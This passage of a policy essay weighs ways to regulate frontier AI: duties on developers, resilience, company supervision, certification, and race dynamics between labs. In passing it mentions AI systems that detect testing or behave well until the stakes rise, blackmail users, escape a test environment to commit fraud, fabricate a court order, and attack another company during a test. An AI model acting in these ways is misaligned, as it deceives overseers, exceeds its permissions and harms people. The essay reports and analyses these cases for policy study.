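Structural risk is a good argument against relying on laws about malice, but a weaker argument for imposing duties on developers. By Shah and colleagues' definition, making one system safer would not prevent this kind of harm, and they leave it out of their plan because addressing it often requires new norms or institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control. Much of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people who lose their income can still meet their needs, neither of which a pre-release model test can do.

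Supporters can still argue that a law changes the behaviour of all companies at once, which no single company can do. Uber's engineers might have left emergency braking switched on if every competitor had faced the same rule. A duty on all developers can therefore reduce the pressure to take risks, even if it can't stop millions of workers losing their jobs.

### One flaw in many products

Bengio and colleagues note that companies frequently adapt general-purpose models for particular fields. A hospital, a bank and a school may therefore use differently named products that all run on one model. If that model has a flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code when time is limited, every product built on it may have the same flaw.

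Shared flaws also change the pattern of harm. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different, unrelated AI tool, and each tool fails on one day in every 1,000. On an average day one company's tool fails, and the other companies can take over its customers. Now suppose all the tools run on the same model and fail only because of a flaw in it. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 tools fail on the same day, so no company can take over another's customers. A regulator who examined each tool separately would record the same failure rate in both cases.

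Supporters of risk-based rules argue that it is therefore cheaper to make the developer responsible for testing. Otherwise, 1,000 companies would each have to test for the flaw, and most lack the expertise and access to do it well. If the developer tests the model once, all of them benefit. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also correct it for every customer at once. This partly answers Perault's concern about startups, because a small firm that builds on someone else's model could rely on the developer's tests instead of paying for its own.

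Many experts also see the developer as the most responsible party. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' responses. Its 272 participants rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks. For nearly all risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was "highly" or "primarily" responsible. Users were rated at most moderately responsible. The experts largely agreed about this even for malicious use. However, they gave similarly high ratings to those who govern AI, and a judgement about who is responsible does not establish which legal duty would work.

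The argument covers only flaws in the model itself. An employer can make a sound model discriminate by giving it biased instructions, and a bank can make a small error expensive by letting an agent move money without approval. Further training by another company can remove safeguards that the developer tested. Relying on one test is also risky, since a flaw that the developer misses will reach everyone who uses the model. That danger is real if models can detect when they are being tested. A single duty on the developer can replace a lot of duplicated work, but companies that use AI in sensitive settings would still need to check their own products.

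### Harm that nobody can undo

Most law tolerates some trial and error. After a factory accident, victims sue, the company pays, and engineers and legislators learn how to prevent the next one. This works if the victims survive, someone can pay for the damage, and society lasts long enough to apply the lessons.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate catastrophes from which humanity could eventually recover from those that would permanently end or cripple civilisation. They conclude that people have to prevent the second kind, because nobody can learn from it afterwards. Shah and colleagues similarly say that developers must decide how to reduce severe harms before observing them.

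Smaller events can also be irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. In the production web story, people could have shut the automated companies down early on, but later they would have had to choose between living with the damage and losing their food supply. The flash crash was recoverable because regulators and exchanges could still intervene. An ex post rule would have been adequate there, but it might not be for a similar failure in a power network or a weapons system.

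Supporters conclude that legislatures should act before the hazards are proven, because a legislature can repeal an unnecessary safety rule but may not get another chance if it waits too long.

Acting early also carries risks, so that comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed but acting early can entrench measures that don't work. Agencies and companies get used to a rule and may defend it long after the reasons for it have gone. Delaying a model can also do permanent harm. If safety rules hold back one that would have helped to find a new medicine, some patients will die before the medicine arrives. The argument from irreversibility is therefore convincing for a few extreme hazards and for steps such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but it doesn't justify treating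 every new model as a potential catastrophe.

### Kaminski's criticism

Some critics think risk-based rules protect people too little. Margot Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) examines the draft AI Act, the EU's data protection law and several American proposals. She uses "risk regulation" broadly, and many of the laws she discusses apply to particular uses, but the way of thinking she criticizes could affect rules on models just as easily.

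One weakness of risk-based regulation is that regulators favour harms they can measure. Risk analysts usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. This works for car crashes and wrong doses of medicine, but Kaminski doubts that anyone can do it for lost privacy, dignity or fairness. If regulators ask engineers to set an acceptable level of unfairness, the engineers make a political decision that looks like a technical one. Analysts also tend to add up effects over a whole population, so a large benefit to most people can hide severe harm to a minority.

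She also argues that risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology and addresses only how to repair it. One of her examples is an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra care. It used predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill patients were. Black patients with the same illnesses generated lower costs, partly because they had worse access to care, so relying on cost reduced the number of Black patients the algorithm identified by more than half. The researchers who discovered this proposed a better measure, but did not propose that hospitals stop using the algorithm.

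Finally, laws of this type seldom give injured people a way to seek compensation. A developer may pay a fine to the state while the person its system harmed gets nothing. Kaminski thinks that through lawsuits, victims also have their grievances taken seriously and regulators learn where a rule has failed. Regulation can even take away existing rights to sue. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal regulation of a medical device prevented injured patients from suing under state law.

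Supporters can accept much of this and still defend duties on developers. Kaminski herself has called for preventive rules on AI, because victims often can't show what caused their injury and such rules can influence a system's design. She also points out that some risk regulation is much stricter than the kind she criticises. American law bans new medicines and nuclear reactors until regulators consider them safe enough, so it doesn't assume they will be used. A law on frontier models could likewise let a regulator block a release.

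A legislature can also address the lack of individual rights when it drafts the law, by stating that a developer remains liable to people it injures even if it passes its safety tests. Victims would then have a claim, and the records developers must keep could help them prove it.

The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. Supporters might say that duties on frontier models deal with deaths and physical destruction, and that civil rights and privacy law can cover other harms, but they would then be admitting that risk-based rules are not enough on their own. Catastrophes are also difficult to measure. Kaminski observes that complex systems tend to produce many tiny failures and a few enormous ones, which are hard to predict from past experience. A regulator who acted only on well-measured risks might therefore miss the hazards that supporters fear most.

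### Whether speculative hazards justify unlimited control

Opponents worry that nothing will limit regulators if they don't need good measurements. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth has an expected toll of 8,000 lives. Someone who raises the estimate to one in a thousand, without any data, gets eight million. A government could use such figures to justify almost anything, including monitoring every computer, which Howard warned about.

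Supporters can reply that the same reasoning applies to the controls, and in principle this is a good answer. Grey and Segerie count a permanent totalitarian regime, alongside extinction, among the catastrophes AI could cause. A state that watched every computer and decided who could use advanced AI would make that outcome more likely. Anyone who takes unlikely disasters seriously has to include this one, so the argument can't support unlimited control.

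Kaminski describes a moderate and a strict form of the precautionary principle. The moderate form allows a government to act before scientists have proved that something is dangerous, while the strict form requires regulation until it is clear that there is no danger of serious harm. Supporters of risk-based rules need only the moderate form, and they can ask for duties that depend on what a particular model can do.

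Shah and colleagues show how this could work for misuse. They focus on dangers where they can foresee how the necessary abilities might arise, and leave more speculative ones to later research. They then test whether a model has the abilities to help with a serious attack. If it does not, they consider extra safeguards unnecessary, so the developer would have to do little beyond testing. If it does, the developer protects the weights from theft, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and watches for people who try to get around the safeguards.

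Google DeepMind would be subject to any such law, so a government may not want to let the company choose the tests. It is also hard to say how much ability is too much. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still find it difficult to judge when a model is likely enough to undermine human control that the law should require precautions.

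## Proposals that target neither uses nor models

Researchers find it hard to say how capable a model must be before the law should treat it as dangerous, and legislators find it just as hard to foresee every harmful use. Several writers propose other targets for policy to avoid both problems. Their proposals include strengthening defences where attacks succeed, supervising the largest AI companies as organisations, and requiring companies to manage their own risks while outsiders check their work.

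### Strengthening the targets

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but that people can stay in control of it and the biggest changes will take decades because organisations adapt slowly. They recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Governments and companies would act in advance so that fewer attacks succeed and the successful ones do less damage.

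A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password may use a model to search social media for personal details and write a convincing email. Marketers do both too, so the difficulty is the same as with fake reviews. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather improve email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders.

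Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, they point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. But they became mainly a tool for defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Companies also learned to fix flaws faster and to pay outsiders who reported them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that for a time during this change, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect that AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

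### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with "extraordinary" government intervention, which they identify by three features. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of anticipated harm rather than harm that has occurred. It restricts parties who are not directly responsible, such as a developer whose customer turns out to be a criminal. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. A measure can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be.

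Risk-based rules differ under this test. A statute requiring developers to test models before release has the first two marks but not the third, because a legislature debated and passed it. The Trump administration's export controls on Anthropic's models, imposed without a public explanation, come much closer to having all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan also share Howard's doubt that governments can keep models out of reach, since AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. They say the gap between the best models and those the public can use is "at most a few months". A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps approve each release, and eventually control where researchers may work. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

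Here too, one can reply that a delay gives defenders time to prepare. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic withheld a model from the public but gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, and they accept that testing before release could help in the same way. A short restriction on a model can therefore support resilience, but it does little good unless someone repairs the hospital's computers in the meantime.

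They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who thought their first essay might be badly wrong about the future. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he called it one of the best pieces of writing on AI, then considered what would happen if AI learned to build better AI, which built better AI in turn. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, that there is a 60% chance of reaching this point by 2028. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar objection, expecting AI to start improving itself in a cycle within two to ten years and to overturn any calculation about what AI can't do. Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal, and that this can justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

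If Thompson is right about the speed of AI progress, resilience has a serious problem, because much of it depends on slow institutions. A hospital that takes a year to replace old software would be defending itself against last year's attacks. Delaying criminals' access to the latest model would also matter far more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow, because if each model could build its successor within weeks, a few months might cover several generations. But speed alone doesn't make restrictions enforceable, and they complain that Thompson is vague about which ones he wants.

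In their first essay, Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that they might be wrong. They describe most of the measures they recommend, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports, as useful whatever happens. A few, such as encouraging open-weight releases, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treated self-improvement as a question on which society needs evidence. They want a broad range of defences centred on resilience, with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as one part.

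### Resilience when nobody attacks

Some of these defences also work against misaligned AI. A DNA company that refuses dangerous orders can stop a misaligned AI agent as well as a terrorist. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore rely on many of the same protections against misalignment. They add that organisations try systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. Societies can also learn from accidents, as when the flash crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt a market when prices move too sharply.

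Resilience is a less convincing proposal when the system that fails already has permission to act. The operator of the power grid had given the controls to the imaginary agent that burned out a transmission line, so better security against intruders would have made no difference. Spare lines and limits on the agent's authority would have helped.

Trials on minor tasks can also mislead if a system behaves well only until the stakes rise. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such deception an engineering problem, and point out that investigators can examine a system's internal workings. But the developer of a closed model controls that access, so this defence depends on the developer.

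Slow harms, such as widening inequality or the decline of a free press, can't be prevented by guarding a single point. Kapoor and Narayanan think that if AI is a normal technology, these harms are far more important than catastrophes. Their remedies include stronger social safety nets and public funding for journalism. These may be good policies, but they have little in common with patching software, and if resilience includes them, it covers much of what any competent government should do.

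Resilience also needs legislators to fund it, agencies to coordinate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to improve their own defences. In their second essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on this "underwhelming" and concede that it is much easier to issue an order to a few AI companies. They count it as an advantage that resilience puts no costs on those companies, but the public and the potential victims would then pay for protection against products that others sell. This resembles an arrangement that Ball called unjust, in which taxpayers had to fund the policing of AI fraud.

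### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, because its services change constantly and their safety depends on what the company keeps doing after release. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time, since a maker usually can't make a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory. Regulators supervise banks as organisations because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

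Some of the dangers they describe have little to do with the properties of any one model. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method and build a powerful model of its own. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer could use a model to trade on financial markets without ever offering it to customers. Two models could also be dangerous only in combination, if one can act independently but has little knowledge of biological weapons and the other has that knowledge but can't act independently.

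A model is also hard to define. Developers adjust their models almost weekly, according to Ball, and a single product may combine several models. A law that requires a safety report for every new model must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid having to define a new model by having the company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems. It would also disclose major decisions made between reports that were likely to add substantial risk.

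They also object that rules about use make people responsible for training flaws they can't detect or correct. If a system blackmails its users, it would make little sense to respond by giving those users more duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using spending to decide which companies the law covers. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. By their count, five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A small startup could tell from its accounts that it was exempt, and legislators would not need to revise the spending threshold as often as a compute threshold, which new training methods can quickly make obsolete. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related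 firms as one.

The proposal specifies whom to regulate but not what they must do, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they might disagree with each other about the details. The duties could be as light as publishing information about risky activities or as heavy as the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. Someone who fears that regulation will slow research could accept the light duties and reject the heavy ones, so agreeing to regulate companies leaves much of the original dispute unresolved.

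The main weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, a form of resilience. They would still supervise the largest companies, where they expect new dangers to appear first.

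### Requiring companies to manage their own risks

A legislature that decides to regulate developers still has to define their duties. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Regulators can write detailed specifications for a scalpel because they know how surgeons use it, but they can't do so for a tool with countless uses.

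Regulators can give companies more flexibility by setting a standard for results and letting them decide how to meet it, but regulators still have to know which results to measure. A model that takes orders at a restaurant might easily pass a test of whether it sends the right dishes to the kitchen. If the restaurant then lets it answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill someone, and the test would not have covered that danger. Lawsuits can deal with harms that nobody foresaw, but only after they happen.

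Coglianese and Crum therefore prefer management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to write a plan for identifying its risks, carry it out, record what happens and revise the plan as people discover new uses. Independent auditors, government inspectors or both check the plan and whether the company follows it. Regulators could order an emergency audit if they learned of a dangerous defect. The best argument for this approach is that it gives the work to developers, who can study how people use their models and change the models in response, so regulators don't need detailed knowledge of every product.

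But Coglianese and Crum's case for relying on firms assumes that the company with the most information also has the right incentives to act on it, which it may not have. They warn that managers' efforts may slacken if regulators stop paying attention, so the approach needs a well-funded agency with highly skilled staff. If the company decides how much risk is acceptable, a diligent auditor can establish that it kept its promises, but those promises may have been weak. California's SB 53 has a similar limitation where it penalises developers for breaking safety frameworks they wrote themselves.

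### Certification in exchange for legal protection

In 2025, Ball proposed that private organisations set safety and security standards for AI. A government commission would license several of these organisations, and each would publish its own standards. A developer could choose one organisation, undergo a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort.

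A developer would lose the protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or if its certifier found that it had broken the rules. The protection would not cover the developer's own use of its models, so victims could still sue if a model escaped from the company's testing environment and began defrauding people. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

Ball argues mainly that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, even though the swindler used its network. Without some protection from liability, he fears, juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the industry's first safety rules, one lawsuit at a time. Competing certifiers could experiment with different methods, and open-weight developers could have standards suited to their products.

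Competition could also attract developers to the most lenient certifier. Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer that certifier had approved would lose protection, which would give careful companies a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to impose such a broad penalty if most of the industry used the same certifier. Certifiers would also need to recruit experts from the companies they audit. Ball suggests making those experts sell their shares, or limiting how many of a certifier's staff come from the industry.

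Victims would bear much of the bargain's cost. In Ball's example of an agent that commits 10,000 frauds in a day, a certified developer that was careless but not grossly negligent would owe them nothing. He offers a variant in which full protection ends at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, courts might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise. If each fraud cost its victim $1,000, the total would be only $10 million, so the variant would not help the victims in his example.

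### Which side each proposal is closer to

Resilience is closer to the purpose-based position because it mostly leaves developers free to build and release what they like. Kapoor and Narayanan approve of regulators focusing on AI use over development, with exceptions such as transparency. An episode in their second essay suggests the kind of law they prefer. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US senator's bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime, so it targeted their purpose rather than the hazard in the information.

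They do support some duties on developers, however. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports independent audits and measures to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring. Such rules apply whatever a developer or its customers intend.

Company supervision is closer to the risk-based position. Ball and Ramakrishnan use spending to decide which firms to cover, but they want to cover those firms because of the harm the firms' systems might cause. The duties would apply before any harm occurred, regardless of what customers wanted to do with the systems. Management-based regulation is also closer to the risk-based position when it binds the developers of general-purpose models, since their plans have to cover accidents as well as crimes. But Coglianese and Crum think much of the danger depends on how and where people use a tool,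 and they want users to manage risks too. A hospital's plan for a diagnostic system would cover one purpose, so management-based regulation could also serve a purpose-based law.

Ball's certificates combine the two approaches. The audits would examine a developer's precautions regardless of who its customers were, but the legal protection would cover only misuse. Suppose a business tells an AI agent to collect debts aggressively, and the agent invents a court order to frighten someone into paying. A certified developer would be protected if this counted as the customer's misuse, but the victim could sue the developer if it counted as a malfunction. To settle which it was, a court would have to decide what the customer had meant the agent to do.

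## Whether developers' own incentives make them careful enough

Ball's certificates would protect developers from some lawsuits, so his plan relies on developers having other reasons to be careful. Many people assume they do, because a company gains nothing from building a system that destroys humanity. If self-interest makes developers careful enough, the law can leave them alone and concentrate on criminals.

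*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), states the argument that self-interest will make developers careful: "If everyone dies, they die too." The book contends that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone no matter who built it. The companion raises this argument as a question readers would naturally ask, then tries to answer it.

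### What developers have to lose

Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons for caution. If a company's agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can move to a rival. A developer could lose thousands of customers at once over a flaw in a widely used model. Victims may sue, and newspapers will name the company. These losses are far more likely than extinction, so they probably influence daily decisions more.

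Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can reward caution. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The evidence is his own account of his company, and the mechanism only works for practices that recruits have heard about. He also says that the opposite pressure, a commercial race to the bottom, is "very real".

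In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) concludes from the industry's calls for a slowdown that AI leaders should "look within for solutions" instead of passing the problem to politicians.

These are good reasons to believe that developers don't want a disaster, but people often take too little care to prevent things they don't want. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to open and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver is willing to try even though he doesn't want to crash and would die with his passengers.

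The argument from self-interest is therefore much better evidence that developers mean no harm than that they take enough care. If it is right, a law that punishes malicious developers will apply to almost nobody and will do nothing about careless ones.

A developer's self-interest also protects its customers better than it protects outsiders. A bank that loses money because of a faulty agent will complain and may switch to another developer. If criminals use the same model to attack a hospital that isn't a customer, the hospital has no business to withdraw, and the developer bears none of its losses unless the hospital sues successfully. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

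### Harm missing from the company's accounts

Suppose, to use illustrative figures, that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, because a loss that size would bankrupt it. Its expected loss is 0.5% of that, or $5 billion. On average it comes out $5 billion ahead, so it releases the model.

But the catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Society's expected loss is $500 billion.

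| | Company's view | Society's view |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 0.5% chance | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Highest chance at which a $10 billion gain covers the expected loss | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected saving from halving the 0.5% chance | $2.5 billion | $250 billion |

If the chance of catastrophe is between 0.01% and 1%, the company profits on average from a release that costs society more than the company earns. A fair calculation would also include the benefit to customers. But even if customers gained another $100 billion, the expected loss at a 0.5% chance of catastrophe would be more than four times the total benefit.

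The last row is the most relevant to regulation, because developers usually decide how much to spend on safety rather than whether to release anything. If halving the risk costs $3 billion, the company loses money by doing it, but society gains more than 80 times the cost. This is true even if no one at the company wants a catastrophe.

The gap closes when the possible harm is smaller. If the worst accident would cost $1 billion and the victims can make the company pay, the company has as much reason to prevent it as society does. This probably holds for most of the ordinary errors that chatbots and agents make, so self-interest may make developers careful enough about most accidents but not about the largest ones.

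The risk to executives' own lives may not make them careful enough, because an executive has only one of the eight billion lives at stake but may receive a noticeable share of the profits. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that their model is dangerous, and who cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, so they may continue with the project if cancelling it would damage their career badly.

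### What lawsuits can correct

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, showed that legal liability gives people too little reason to take care when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. They also do too much of the risky activity and have less reason to buy insurance, since it would partly cover losses they would never have paid themselves.

How much this weakens a company's incentives depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If the $1 trillion in the example consists entirely of damages, the $3 billion precaution saves the company only $2.5 billion, so it isn't worth buying. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts consider the precaution part of reasonable care, the company will buy it, because doing so frees it from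 the whole $5 billion of expected damages. Shavell found that a negligence rule can therefore still lead companies to take reasonable care when they could pay for only part of the harm, but not when they have too little to lose.

This is a real advantage of negligence liability, but the company has to be able to predict what a court will consider reasonable. For a new kind of model, nobody may know until after an accident. Courts also have to be still functioning after the accident for anyone to sue.

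In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in general. Lawsuits work better when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. They are also usually cheaper to run, since courts deal only with harm that happens. Safety rules work better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit, for example because the damage is spread thinly over many victims or takes years to appear. He concluded that societies would often need both.

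Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours lawsuits over regulation. But the worst harm would cost more than any company could pay, and smaller harms may be hard to trace, which favours regulation. In Ball's example of 10,000 frauds, a victim who has lost $1,000 has little reason to hire a lawyer and may never learn which model the swindler used.

Martin Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Risks of Risk-Based AI Regulation*, argue for making liability the main regulatory instrument. They criticise the duties on data quality and human oversight in the EU's draft AI Act. Under their alternative, a developer that could be liable for a breach of the law would need to know what went into its model and how to retrain it to remedy the breach. They would also divide liability between developers and deployers according to where the harm came from, so that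 each had a reason to fix the problems within its control.

Their proposal suits problems such as a biased hiring tool, because the victims can sue, the company can pay and engineers can correct the model. It is much weaker against a loss of $100 trillion, which no developer or insurer could pay. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large disasters, since an insurer would charge careless developers more.

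### Why people who fear a disaster keep building

Some developers who think AI could kill everyone quit, but others keep working on it, which suggests that fear of dying is not enough to make developers careful. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger was still working there when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, although he considers the current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*).

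Executives have given similar figures. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Amodei as putting the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. It also quotes Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." A 10% risk is 10,000 times the maximum that engineers generally allow when designing a bridge, which is a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years.

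Nobody can reliably calculate such numbers, so they are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. They are better evidence about incentives, because these people work in an industry that they believe, or at least say, might kill them.

MacCarthy and Beier think developers take part in building dangerous AI mainly because they consider it inevitable. Suppose an executive believes that the chance of disaster is 20% if her company stays out and 15% if it takes part, because her company would be more careful than the others. Taking part is then the safer choice for her, even though a 15% chance of disaster is appalling. Amodei defends Anthropic on similar grounds, arguing that its existence can lower the overall risk from AI.

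But every company can reason like this. In 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that if advanced AI was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The two men helped to found OpenAI that year, and people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Each company may have been sincere about safety, but each also gave the others another competitor. Musk, who now has his own AI company, said in 2025 that AI development was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant".

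*Making Sense of the Death Race* gives such calculations some weight but gives more to ordinary human error. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, presumably wanted to live as much as any AI executive does, but he died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. The companion also suggests that founders are unusually optimistic, because people who expected alignment to be very difficult did not start companies like OpenAI. If that is right, the industry has selected its leaders partly for their low estimates of the danger, and fear of death will restrain them less than it would most people.

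Even a deliberate limit on risk can fail if each company applies it separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development in return for AI's help against other threats to humanity. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If every new model carried an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

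He also points out that the taxi driver at least asked his passengers, while AI companies haven't asked the public. An executive who would die in a disaster has accepted that risk for himself, perhaps in exchange for a fortune, but this doesn't mean other people have accepted it.

### How a race punishes caution

MacCarthy and Beier compare the race between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that slows down while its rivals continue may fall behind for good, so they all press ahead.

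*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models this idea mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

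A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus a number called enmity, which measures how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for the rival to win, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes full care, the other team can win by choosing a level of care slightly below 0.8. Winning would then be worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win safely, so it cuts corners. The leader has to cut corners too, until its care falls to 0.4. At that point, the other team could win only by taking less than 0.2 care, which would be worth less to it than the 0.2 (half of 0.4) it gets by letting the leader win. The leader wins with a 60%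 chance of disaster. In general, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same enmity and a lead of only 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

Both teams in this model consider a disaster the worst possible result, but they cut corners on safety because each would rather risk one than lose.

Adding teams increases the danger when all of them know one another's skill, because with more teams the best two are likely to be closer in skill. It also increases the danger when no team knows even its own skill. When each team knows only its own skill, adding teams increases the danger if skill matters little compared with care, but can reduce it if skill matters a lot.

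A more surprising finding is that the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is slightly behind can tell how much care it must give up to win. Without that information, it has less reason to give up safety, because doing so might gain it nothing. Rules that make companies disclose what their models can do could therefore make the race more dangerous, but disclosing how carefully they work could reassure rivals that nobody is neglecting safety.

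The model has a single race with a single prize, while real companies release many AI models and share the market. It also leaves out courts, customers and agreements between teams. Still, it shows that even a strong wish to avoid disaster may not keep a company careful when the race is close, as the real one is. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

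Some of the competitors agree with this diagnosis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first step alone. The other two depend on other companies and on governments, and Amodei says that some forms of cooperation between companies would need government support to be legal.

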